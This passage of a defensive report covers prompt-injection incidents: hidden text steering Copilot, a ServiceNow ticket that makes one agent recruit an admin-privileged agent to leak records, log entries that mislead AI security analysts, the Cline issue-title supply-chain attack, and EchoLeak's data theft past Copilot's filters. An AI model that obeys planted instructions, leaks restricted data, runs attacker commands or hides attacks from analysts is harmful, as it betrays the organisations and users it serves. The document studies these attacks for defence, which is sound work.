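Until a better fix exists, Måløy advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before giving them to Copilot, and check Copilot's output before sharing or reusing it. Microsoft gives similar advice. These steps can help, but each offers only partial protection.

Word's Document Inspector (File > Info > Check for Issues > Inspect Document) is the obvious tool for reviewing an attachment. It can find text formatted with Word's Hidden font effect, which hides words on the page, but Smith, citing Microsoft's guidance, points out that it does not detect white text on a white background. A user could therefore inspect Måløy's file, get a clean result and attach the file with more confidence.

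Two other checks are better suited to this attack. A user can select all the text in a copy of the document and set the font colour to Automatic, which turns white words black on a white page. Selecting everything in the body of a Word document leaves out the headers and footers, so the user has to check those separately. The user can also export the document as plain text and read that, which is more thorough but tedious for a sixty-page file.

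Hidden text does not prove that somebody planned an attack. Smith notes that templates, accessibility work, redactions and formatting mistakes can all leave text that a reader does not see. Staff would need to read the passage and judge whether it addresses an AI system.

None of this helps when Copilot chooses the sources, because a user cannot inspect a file in advance without knowing that Copilot will pick it. Smith suggests keeping approved source material apart from incoming files, and avoiding broad requests that let Copilot select documents for important reports. Both suggestions are practical, but they give up some of the convenience that Work IQ is meant to provide.

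The advice about outside documents also stops helping once the hidden instructions have been copied into an internal document. The colleague in Måløy's example receives a report from someone he knows in his own department, so he has no reason to distrust it. Malwarebytes adds that the attack can be difficult to trace because legitimate users create and edit the infected files. The best chance to stop the spread is for the first employee to check her draft before sharing it.

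How carefully the user checks Copilot's output makes a great difference. After the disclosure, the help desk of ACORD, a standards organisation for the insurance industry, told its users about the invisible text and asked them to give Copilot's output "a quick read" before sharing it. A quick read might catch a halved revenue figure if the reader remembers the real one, but it would not catch white text, so a user could correct the figures and still send out a document containing the hidden instructions.

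Smith instead recommends checking names, dates, totals, conclusions and links against the source material, using Track Changes or Word's document comparison. This is more likely to find an altered figure, but it uses up much of the time that Copilot saved. According to The Next Web, checking everything the assistant touches is not far from doing the work yourself. A company could reasonably reserve the full check for documents that lead to payments, contracts or published accounts, and accept more risk elsewhere.

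Måløy has also proposed that generated documents include a record of their source files and the changes the model made. TechRadar notes that this would let a company trace an injection afterwards but would not prevent one. A later section covers how to find and remove the copies.

A user can also turn Copilot off by clearing the Enable Copilot box in Word's options. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, gives instructions for this and promotes a setting in its own product that does the same. It also describes how an administrator can stop the Copilot chat from appearing by default in Microsoft's office programs, but adds that this does not stop the attack. Turning Copilot off protects the documents that this user writes, but an infected report in a shared folder stays infected, and a colleague who still uses Copilot can draft from it.

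## ServiceNow: a support ticket that borrows an administrator's access

Måløy's hidden text worked through a single assistant, but a poisoned support ticket can do more if the AI that reads it can call on other agents with stronger tools. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for online business software, published a demonstration of this on Now Assist, the AI features of ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests, personnel matters and security incidents. The attacker could create tickets but not read anyone else's. After an administrator asked an AI agent to categorise the attacker's ticket, the text of a restricted ticket appeared in it.

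AppOmni describes the attack as a "unique kind" of second-order prompt injection. The planted text makes one AI agent get a more powerful one to carry out the attack. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the finding as "risk research, not an incident report".

### How one ticket's text ended up in another

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, made two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents available in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and summarises them so that staff can categorise them. The other, the record-management agent, can read, create and update tickets and related records. The attack then went as follows:

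1. **The attacker writes a ticket.** The description contains instructions for any AI agent that reads it. They present copying the text of a restricted ticket into this one as a necessary part of the job, and suggest getting help from other agents. The attacker needs only the permission to create a ticket.
2. **An administrator asks the categorising agent to handle the ticket.** The agent now runs with the administrator's permissions.
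3. **The categorising agent reads the description and obeys it.** Its own job is to read and summarise, so it needs another agent to do the copying.
4. **The platform assigns the copying to the record-management agent.** This agent also runs with the administrator's permissions.
5. **The record-management agent reads the restricted ticket and pastes its text into the attacker's.** The administrator has permission to do both.
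6. **The attacker opens the ticket and reads the text.** The attacker owns this ticket, so ordinary permissions are enough.

The attacker also had to name the ticket to copy. The two tickets in the test had consecutive numbers, so the attacker could easily have guessed the right one. AppOmni published no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

### Why the access rules did not help

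ServiceNow protects records with access control lists, which are rules about who may read or change them. The rule on the restricted ticket blocked the attacker from opening it directly. When the record-management agent opened the ticket, the rule was checked against the administrator's permissions and correctly allowed access. The check did not depend on who wrote the instruction. The rule also applied only to the restricted ticket, so it did not protect the ticket's text once that text was in the attacker's ticket.

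This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, but Hardy's compiler had wide permissions of its own, while a Now Assist agent by default takes on the permissions of whoever starts it. That default stops junior employees from using an agent to see more than they could see alone, but it gives no protection when a junior employee writes the ticket and an administrator starts the agent.

ServiceNow has a second set of access rules, for the agents themselves, but these control only who may start an agent. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, customers often wrongly assume that the rules also limit what the agent does. In AppOmni's test, the administrator was allowed to start both agents, so these rules didn't block either one.

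The same page describes an alternative called an AI user, an identity with fixed permissions that the agent uses no matter who starts it. A company could give a categorising agent an AI user with very few permissions. But ServiceNow's main example is an agent that needs more access than the person using it, and giving an agent that extra access would make the problem worse.

### Three defaults and two hidden components

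Now Assist agents can find one another without anybody building them into a single workflow. AppOmni identified three conditions for this, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

- **The language model must support agent discovery.** Customers could choose between two models at the time, and both supported it.
- **The agents must belong to the same team.** ServiceNow automatically groups agents into a team when an administrator deploys them to the same chat channel. AppOmni found that users often don't realise this.
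- **The agents must be discoverable.** ServiceNow marks them as discoverable when somebody publishes them.

Two components then run in the background. The reasoning engine, which ServiceNow calls the AiA ReAct Engine, passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When a task needs an agent, the orchestrator searches the team's discoverable agents for the most suitable one. In the demonstration, the task was to copy text from one record to another, and the orchestrator chose the agent that manages records. AppOmni's description does not suggest that either component checked whether the administrator had asked for any copying.

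ServiceNow has a good reason to let agents cooperate, because together they can handle an employee's request from a single message. ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents* gives the example of a forgotten password. One agent interprets the request, another verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password.

AppOmni says the attack also requires that the agents' tools run without asking a person for approval. The Hacker News reported that attackers could exploit Now Assist's default configurations, which is true of the three discovery settings. But approval is set separately for each tool, and it is unclear whether the tools that read and updated the tickets had it turned off by default.

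### The filter was on

ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was active throughout the test. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, the filter uses a language model trained to recognise techniques such as role play, persuasion and orders to ignore other instructions. ServiceNow acknowledges that the filter may miss some attempts. The text in AppOmni's ticket would be hard to catch because it described the copying as a normal step in handling a ticket. Måløy's instructions also looked like routine office work.

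Even when the filter is on, by default it only records a suspected injection and lets the AI continue. An administrator has to turn on blocking separately. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described this arrangement in July 2025, before AppOmni published. AppOmni does not specify whether blocking was on, so the filter may have missed the injection, or it may have logged the injection without stopping the agents.

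When the filter blocks a harmless request by mistake, the employee gets an error message instead of a summary. ServiceNow advises customers to study the logs for a while before turning blocking on. It also warns in a training video that blocking slows responses, though it says this about the related filter for offensive content.

### Administrator roles and outgoing email

In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent assign new roles to the attacker's account, including the administrator role. This is much more serious than one stolen ticket, because the attacker could then log in and use the new permissions directly. On a ServiceNow system that could send email, he also made an agent send information out of the organisation.

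The possible damage depends on the tools of every agent in the team, so an attack through the categorising agent could trigger any action the other agents could take with an administrator's permissions.

### Intended behaviour, or a flaw?

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. No component malfunctioned, but because ServiceNow treats the behaviour as intended, there is no patch to install, and each customer has to find and change the settings itself.

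AppOmni had a commercial interest in the attack. On 19 November 2025, it announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents and blocks injections (AppOmni, 2025), and its article about the attack recommends the product repeatedly. Costello told The Hacker News that organisations that weren't closely examining their Now Assist configurations were "likely already at risk". That claim is too broad, because the attack needs a powerful agent in the same team, tools that run without approval, and somebody with high privileges who directs an agent to the hostile ticket.

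ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, though, and most of the recommended fixes are settings that customers already have, so the finding does not depend on AppOmni's sales pitch. AppOmni also has the better argument about the defaults, because an administrator who adds a ticket summariser to a chat channel has little reason to expect that a stranger's ticket can now reach every tool in that channel. In *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, ServiceNow employee MdKamranA accepts the general point that every input becomes a possible attack route when an agent can act without approval.

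ServiceNow has since removed the record-management agent as part of its immediate response to a different flaw. AppOmni had found that outsiders could impersonate ServiceNow users and give orders to agents in their name. ServiceNow fixed that flaw on 30 October 2025, so the exact demonstration may have stopped working about three weeks before it became public. AppOmni notes that customers can still build equally powerful agents.

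Other changes help less directly. New ServiceNow systems block access to an agent unless an administrator has written a rule allowing it, but existing customers have to opt in. This limits who can start an agent, so it would not have stopped AppOmni's administrator. In April 2026, ServiceNow demonstrated a feature that alerts an administrator to a prompt injection, shows the extent of the possible damage and disables the agent, according to TechTarget. That could shorten an attack, but only if ServiceNow detects the injection.

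ServiceNow also has a kill switch for runaway agents. According to its *Now Assist AI agents reference*, the switch reacts when at least 25 records have each triggered an agent five or more times, and by default it only issues a warning. An attack that involves two tickets would fall far below that threshold.

### What the safer settings cost

AppOmni recommends monitoring agents, grouping them into smaller teams and requiring human approval for powerful tools. ServiceNow also offers role filtering, which limits the permissions an agent can inherit from the person who starts it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* described this feature under the name role masking in September 2025, before AppOmni published its recommendations.

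| Setting | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised execution for tools that change records or send email | A person approves each action first | Work waits for approval, and people who approve many routine actions may stop reading them |
| Autonomous override left off, as it is by default | Supervised tools keep asking for approval | Workflows that contain such tools cannot run unattended |
| A separate team for each task | A tricked summariser cannot recruit agents outside its team | Agents cannot help with requests that nobody planned for |
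| Role filtering | The agent gets only the roles its builder approved | The agent fails if the builder leaves out a role it needs |
| Monitoring of agents' actions | Staff can see when an agent departs from the original request | More alerts to review, possibly after the data has gone |

Putting agents in separate teams seems the best trade-off for a company that mainly wants summaries and categories. The separation works even if nobody notices the attack, and a categorising agent seldom needs help from one that can rewrite records. A company that bought Now Assist so that agents could solve unforeseen problems together would lose more by separating them.

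Supervised execution is the most direct remedy, but as of September 2026, ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* still describes it as optional for whoever sets up the tool. It also depends on the approver recognizing a bad request. In AppOmni's scenario, the administrator would see a request to update a ticket that an agent was already working on, and would have to notice that the new text came from somewhere else.

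The approval also has to come from the right person. In the impersonation flaw, the record-management agent's tool for creating records required approval, but the attacker could pose as the user and grant it.

Role filtering would probably work better against the role assignments than against the copying. An agent that categorises tickets doesn't need to make anyone an administrator, so its builder can leave that power out. But an agent that has to read the whole queue could still read a restricted ticket in it.

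### Log entries written by the attacker

The attacker AppOmni described needed a ServiceNow account, but security teams also use AI to read text from people who have no account. A company's web server may log the address a visitor requests, the browser name sent with the request, and the username from a failed login. The visitor can put almost anything in these fields. LevelBlue, which sells managed security services, pointed out in September 2025 that many security teams feed such logs to chatbots that summarise them.

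Even a failed or blocked break-in leaves a record, which may become an alert and then a ticket, so the attacker does not have to break in first. ServiceNow also sells Now Assist for security incidents.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text misled an AI analyst. They generated artificial logs, including 120 that recorded attacks in each test, and added an instruction to a field that an attacker could control. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, either label each entry as harmless or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response.

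A blunt order to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but two subtler methods worked much better. One was a forged note from someone in authority, such as a security administrator. The other was a forged end to the log entry, followed by a verdict of "harmless" that looked like the system's own output.

The researchers tried three defences. The first labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a program that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the labels but, instead of removing phrases, allowed the AI to give only preset answers. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded:

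| Task and method | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and phrase removal | Labels and preset answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarising, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarising, forged ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommending, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommending, forged ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

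Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, probably because a summary can be wrong in more ways than a label. With the forged ending and no defence, the model left the attack out, softened the description or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one case it described an obvious SQL injection as routine traffic. It almost never called an attack harmless outright, so a program that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

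No defence was best in every test. Preset answers had the lowest average attack success rate across all tests, at 11.8% compared with 26.6% for no defence, but they let through more forged authority in the labelling task than labelled fields alone. A preset answer restricts only the form of the output, and the model has still read the forged note before choosing one. Pandey and Bhujang did not test phrase removal combined with preset answers, which might have done better than either.

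These rates should not be applied to current products, because the researchers tested one model on artificial logs. Real systems cut fields short and rewrite them, which could break an injection or help it. Such figures also go out of date quickly. The researchers' simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that the blunt order would work 92% of the time in the undefended labelling task, but the actual rate was zero.

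### Wrong machines, missing attacks and changed settings

Other tests were single demonstrations of different kinds of harm. LevelBlue wrote instructions into the username and domain of a failed login. The instructions were meant to make the AI's summary name a payroll computer as the source of the attempt and to hide the change from the analyst. An analyst who believed the summary might investigate the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere. LevelBlue did not name the model, and one crafted example does not show how often the trick would work.

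Sygnia, an incident-response company, reportedly made an AI summary omit malicious activity, according to Nakajima (2026), a talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia. The instructions to the AI were comments inside a command that downloaded Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. A careful analyst might still have found the attack in the raw log, which was visible beside the summary, but a busy one has less reason to check the log when the summary mentions nothing wrong.

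The most serious demonstrations involved agents that could take actions. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* summarises a technique that researchers presented at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026. In one scenario, Cloudflare, a service that protects websites, blocked a hostile request but recorded it, including the attacker's instructions, in a log. An AI agent later reviewed the log entry, followed the instructions and changed the site's DNS settings to send visitors to the attacker's server.

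In a second scenario, a crafted alert in the monitoring service Datadog led a coding agent to run commands and expose login credentials. In a third, a poisoned error report in Sentry, which tracks software faults, influenced an AI-written fix that another coding agent then trusted. This resembles the Cline case in the next section, where an issue report reached other companies' machines.

PointGuard AI sells AI security, so it benefits from alarm about agents. But it cautions that the high success rate reported against the coding agent Claude Code in the Cloudflare test does not apply to every model or deployment.

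The published evidence on security tickets is thin. There appears to be no comparable test of the suspicious emails that employees report to their security team, even though the attacker writes the whole message. The real phishing emails that Barracuda found targeted assistants and their users, which is a related but different problem. There also seems to be no documented case of a log entry misleading a real security team's AI. Nakajima notes that injections aimed at AI-based analysis have appeared, but asks whether they are a realistic threat to security operations. The mechanism is plausible and takes an attacker little effort to try, so a team should test its own tools rather than wait for more evidence.

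Pandey and Bhujang suggest that these tools keep each piece of text labeled with the field it came from, and that the model cite specific fields whenever it judges an event harmless. They would also require evidence that a program can check before the model could recommend taking no action. For severe alerts, they would treat its output only as advice. These rules reduce the time the AI saves, because somebody has to read the evidence again. A team could accept that for the few alerts that would be harmful to miss, and let the AI sort the rest.

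## Cline: an issue report that reached other companies' machines

AppOmni's demonstration on ServiceNow moved text between tickets inside a single organisation, but the Cline incident was a real attack that reached other people's machines. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI tool for programmers, and everyone who installed it in the normal way also got a second AI program they had not asked for. The attacker probably got in through an issue report, the open-source equivalent of a support ticket, that an AI agent read.

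Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can file an issue about a bug. On 21 December 2025 they set up an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to read each new issue and respond to it. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use this agent to take over Cline's releases, and he described how in *Clinejection* (2026).

### From an issue title to the release job

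GitHub runs automated jobs for its users on temporary computers. When somebody opened an issue, Cline's sorting job started Claude and inserted the issue's title into Claude's instructions. Cline had let any GitHub user trigger the job and had given Claude a shell to run commands on the temporary computer. A stranger could therefore use a title to tell Claude to run a command, and Claude could run it.

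Khan's test title looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. npm, the system that distributes JavaScript packages, lets a package's author include a script that runs during installation, so the code ran before Claude could inspect it. The package's address also seemed to belong to Cline, because GitHub makes code in a stranger's copy of a project reachable through the original project's address. Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code in every attempt, though he does not say how many attempts he made.

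The sorting job had few permissions. It could read Cline's code and edit issues but could not change the code, and the only secret it could access directly was a key to Cline's Anthropic account. But it shared a build cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A build cache stores downloaded code libraries so that later jobs do not have to download them again. On GitHub, any job that runs on a project's main branch can write to the cache, even if the job does not need it.

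GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries when the total passes 10 GB. On 20 November 2025, it began doing so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker with code running in the sorting job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entries, then store altered libraries under the same names. The nightly job, which had access to Cline's publishing credentials, would then load and run those libraries at about 2 a.m. UTC.

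Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases. Cline published its nightly and ordinary command-line versions under the same npm package name. The two marketplaces that carry its editor extension tie credentials to the publisher rather than to each extension, so those for the nightly extension could also publish the main one.

Only one step in this chain involved an AI. The attacker's code carried out the later steps, so the issue title never had to copy itself as the Morris II email did. Like the procurement assistant in the contract example, the sorting job would have looked fairly safe in a review of its own permissions.

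### Thirty-nine days without an answer

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline added the sorting job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reported the flaw privately, then tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February |
| 28 January | An unknown account opened an issue with a hostile title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs failed in a suspicious way |
| 9 February | Khan published, and Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes |
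| 10 February | An anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen Cline credentials still worked |
| 11 February | Cline told Khan that it had revoked all of them |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody published the unauthorised version, 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline published version 2.4.0 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Willison (2026) blames the attack on Cline's failure to handle the report promptly, and the dates support this. Cline had nearly four weeks between the first report and the hostile title, and removing the job took half an hour once Cline acted.

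Cline attributes the last eight days to a clerical error. According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), staff replacing the credentials on 9 February deleted the wrong npm token, a long password that lets a program publish packages. They then checked npm's token page for the organisation and saw no active tokens. The exposed token still worked but did not appear on that page.

Package records support the main part of this account. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, compared the unauthorised version, 2.3.0, with a legitimate nightly build. GitHub's automated system had published the nightly build with a signed record of its origin, whereas an ordinary Cline account had published 2.3.0 without one. Publishing with a stolen long-lived token would produce the same records. Plate works for Endor Labs, which sells software security, but anyone can check the records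 on npm.

Cline's own account is the only source for the wrong deletion and the misleading page. Its post-mortem also omits the anonymous warning of 10 February, which Khan had passed on. Cline replied to that warning by firmly stating that no old token was valid, and withdrew the statement only after the release. Testing the old token would have shown in about a minute whether it still worked.

Cline had also told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But the approval covered only releases made through Cline's own process, and anyone who held the token could publish to npm directly.

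### Did the attacker use an issue title?

The best evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, used an AI tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered the deleted issue of 28 January. The issue's title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible in his repository since 2 January, so the attacker did not need to wait for Khan's article. The account that opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error".

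The nightly job began failing three days later. Khan recognised the failures as signs of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had published himself. The anonymous email and the release came after that.

The order of events fits, but the evidence is incomplete. Nobody has published a log of Claude obeying that title, the attacker's scripts are gone, and no public record connects the account that opened the issue with the person who used the token. Bargury nevertheless attributes the attack to that account with "HIGH confidence". SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) is more careful and describes the method of theft as not publicly confirmed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, uses "reportedly" in *Incident 1680* (2026).

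Khan first wrote that it was unclear how the attacker had obtained the credentials, though the sorting job was the obvious candidate. In a later update, reproduced in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, he stated that a different actor had found his test and used it to obtain them. Cline confirmed that the flaw existed and that a third party used the token, but did not specify in its post-mortem how the third party got it.

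The issue title is by far the most likely route, and no source offers another explanation, but this is still an inference. The token must have leaked before the sorting job was removed, so one common version of the story is wrong. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the attack to eight days after Khan's disclosure, but the job no longer existed by then. Snyk sells security software and has a partnership with Cline.

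Bargury found that the same account had probed a test repository a day earlier, one that the software company New Relic had set up for researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards. He concludes that the attacker was probably one of these researchers, trying to make a point. The harmless package is consistent with that, though a researcher with good intentions would not normally install software on strangers' machines.

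### What the release installed

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one in its version number and one added line, which made npm install the latest version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Cline reported that everything else was identical. SafeDep, which sells tools for screening packages, compared the two versions and found the same.

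Security vendors disagreed about the danger. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, called OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it runs a permanent background service with access to passwords and keys. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, sells monitoring for this kind of attack. Plate rated the impact as low because the added line neither installed nor started the background service. Plate's assessment is more convincing, since Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once somebody has set it up, and the victims had only a dormant program on their disks. The serious OpenClaw flaw that Likhith cites affected versions before 2026.1.29, but the added line fetched the latest version.

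The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Bargury objects that a breach of this kind is "as high as it gets". The rating is fair for what happened to users, but Bargury is right about the potential harm, because the same line could have fetched a program that steals passwords. Cline found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions, which have over five million installs, but the nightly job had also held credentials for them.

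### Four thousand downloads

StepSecurity counted approximately 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, a reasonable figure for downloads that several reports then gave as the number of affected machines. One was a blog post titled *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), whose headline the Linux news site LWN repeated. Neither Cline nor the official advisory gives a number of users or machines, so the sources that call the number of affected machines undisclosed are right.

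The figure is also about what one would expect in normal use. Plate counted 418,545 downloads of Cline in the 30 days up to the attack, or roughly 4,650 every eight hours. Many downloads come from build servers, which fetch the same package repeatedly, and from security companies, which scan new releases. But a company that keeps its own copy of npm packages may download a version once and pass it to hundreds of employees. So the number of machines could be well below 4,000 or, less probably, above it.

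Some machines ran the added line. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The researchers gave no count.

Deprecating an npm version attaches a warning but does not remove it, so Plate could still download the 2.3.0 file afterwards. New users got version 2.4.0 by default, but a project that required exactly 2.3.0 could presumably still install it.

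### What the AI contributed

Almost every part of this attack is older than Cline's agent. Houwing (2026) traces the history of attacks on GitHub's build system in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*. In 2024, Khan showed that a job with read-only access and no secrets could poison the cache and use it to attack a release job.

Attackers did this to Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, in December 2024, and no AI was involved. They proposed a code change from a branch (a named line of work) whose name contained a command. A build job pasted the name into a shell, which ran the command. This let the attackers poison the cache, so the project's own release job built two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. They uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

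That is very close to the Cline case, including the forgotten token. The difference is the first step, where Cline had an AI agent instead of code that carelessly pasted a name into a shell. An automatic checker can find that coding mistake, and programmers can fix it as they did SQL injection, but neither remedy works for an agent that has to understand the title. The title in Cline's job would have had no effect if no agent with a shell had read it.

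The agent also made it easier for attackers to find and use a way in, because opening an issue takes less work than proposing a code change. Cline concluded that letting a language model use a shell while it reads text from strangers is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The rest of the damage came from the cache, the shared credentials, the long-lived token and npm's install scripts. A company that fixed only the AI part would still be vulnerable to an attack like the one on Ultralytics.

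### Where the chain could have broken

| Link | Control that would have cut it | What Cline did |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Start it only for trusted contributors, or after a maintainer approves | Removed the sorting job |
| The agent could run commands | Give it tools for reading and labelling only | Removed the job, and promised that future automation will be read-only with no shell |
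| The release job loaded a shared cache | Use no cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials | Adopted on 9 February |
| Nightly credentials could publish ordinary versions | Use separate package names and publisher accounts | Has not listed this among its changes |
| A stolen token kept working for weeks | Issue a short-lived credential for each release and turn tokens off | Adopted after the attack |
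| Staff deleted the wrong token | Try the old token, or match its fingerprint | Adopted after the attack |
| Installing Cline ran the added line | Block install scripts, or wait before installing new versions | Up to each user |

Taking away the shell is the least disruptive of these measures. Cline could have done it with almost no loss of function, because an agent does not need a shell to decide whether an issue is a bug or a request. Dropping the cache from the release job adds a few minutes to each build. Separate credentials for nightly and ordinary releases, a form of separation of duties, would have let the thief publish only test versions.

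Snyk also advises against inserting issue titles into prompts. This advice seems weaker, because an agent that sorts issues has to read the titles somehow, and a title it fetches with a tool can carry the same instructions.

Short-lived credentials would have prevented the release of 17 February, because a credential stolen in January would have expired. Plate's comparison suggests that Cline already used them for at least some builds but had left the old tokens enabled. However, if a poisoned cache corrupts the release job, that job can still obtain a fresh credential and publish a bad version with a valid record of its origin. Cline therefore also needed the cache change, which it made.

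Users could have protected themselves by waiting before installing the new release. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes after it appeared, and Cline replaced it within eight hours. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects packages less than two days old, which would have blocked this one. The same delay holds back urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

Cline's remaining promise is to answer security reports within set times and to monitor the inbox that Khan had written to. The post-mortem lists this as still in progress.

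### The same flaw in other build systems

Other projects had built similar jobs, some from official examples. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, a May 2026 paper, identified the problem in a Google example job that sorts issues with its Gemini model and in a GitHub template that summarises issues. Google changed its example after the researchers reported it.

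GitHub's template is the more instructive of the two because its model can cause code to run without using any tools. The model writes a summary of the issue, and the job pastes that summary into a shell command that posts it as a comment. If a hostile issue gets the model to include the right characters in its summary, the shell can run part of the summary as a command.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attacks on live GitHub jobs that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one high-severity attack succeeded against each provider in the configurations they tested. They describe leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in an issue or in the description of a code change. But coding agents also look in a project for a file of standing instructions from its owners, and the most serious attacks used this file. An outsider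 could add one to a proposed change, and the agent reviewing the change then loaded it as if the owners had written it.

The researchers also checked whether three common simulators would have predicted these results. Of 14 attack routes that worked on real GitHub jobs, the best simulator missed ten and the other two missed all 14, because they did not reproduce details such as where GitHub stores a job's credentials. A company that tests its build agent only in a simulator could therefore miss most of the attacks that would work on its real jobs.

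Requiring a maintainer's approval before the agent starts can stop all the attacks in the study if the maintainer recognises them, but it also removes much of the reason for having an automatic agent. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 job files that mentioned Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's and 1,600 that mentioned Google's. The search measured how common the tools are, but not how many projects let strangers start them.

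Stealing data takes fewer steps than hijacking a release. In *GitLost*, Levi (2026) showed that an issue in an organisation's public repository could make GitHub's own AI agent disclose the contents of the organisation's private repositories. Levi's employer, Noma Security, sells protection for AI agents.

The closest repetition came nine months after Khan's disclosure, at a much larger company. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, started from the agent that labels issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI ran the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain whatever it runs. They escaped from the sandbox, read secrets from the computer's memory and poisoned the build cache, which gave them control over what OpenAI could publish as its official npm package. Programmers download that package millions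 of times a month. The attack was a demonstration, and OpenAI allowed them to publish it. Their company, Depi, sells a product that looks for such attack paths. Depi's customers had seen the warning about Codex before the researchers did, but had taken it for a false alarm.

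## Microsoft 365 Copilot: one email that could expose a user's files

The flaw in Cline's build system depended on an AI that could run commands, but an office assistant can leak data just by showing an answer. The answer can include a picture, which a web browser fetches from the internet automatically. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs used this to get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that companies buy for their staff, by sending a single email.

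Aim Labs, now called Cato AI Labs, named the flaw EchoLeak. The lab belongs to a company that sells protection for AI systems. The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and no one is known to have used it against a real company.

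### From the inbox to a web address

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from whatever the user can read at work, including email, Teams chats, OneDrive files and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites. An outsider cannot use a company's Copilot but can send email to the people who do. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message sits in her mailbox, and she doesn't have to open it.
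2. Later she asks Copilot an ordinary question about her work. Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material on the subject.
3. The instructions in the email make Copilot pick out the most sensitive item it has in front of it. Copilot writes that item into a web address and puts the address in its answer as the location of a picture.
4. Her browser displays the answer and requests the picture. The request delivers the full address, including the stolen item, to the attacker's server. No picture has to exist there.

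The second step depends on retrieval, as in Morris II. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), a report by the researchers who found the vulnerability, describes a long email whose many sections repeated the same instructions under different headings. Each heading named a common staff topic, such as leave or the training of new employees. A retrieval system usually splits a long text into pieces, so each section gave the email another chance to match a question. Chang and colleagues later optimised planted text against a known embedding model to get it retrieved. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, but plain headings were enough to get the email retrieved. Ravia does not report how often this worked.

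### The four safeguards

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public reports, describes four safeguards that the email had to get past.

The first was a classifier that scans incoming text for injections, like ServiceNow's filter. The email never mentioned AI or Copilot and read like instructions for the employee. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, so there is little data to train such classifiers on.

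The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation that works just as well. At this point the researchers could steal data, but only if the employee clicked the link.

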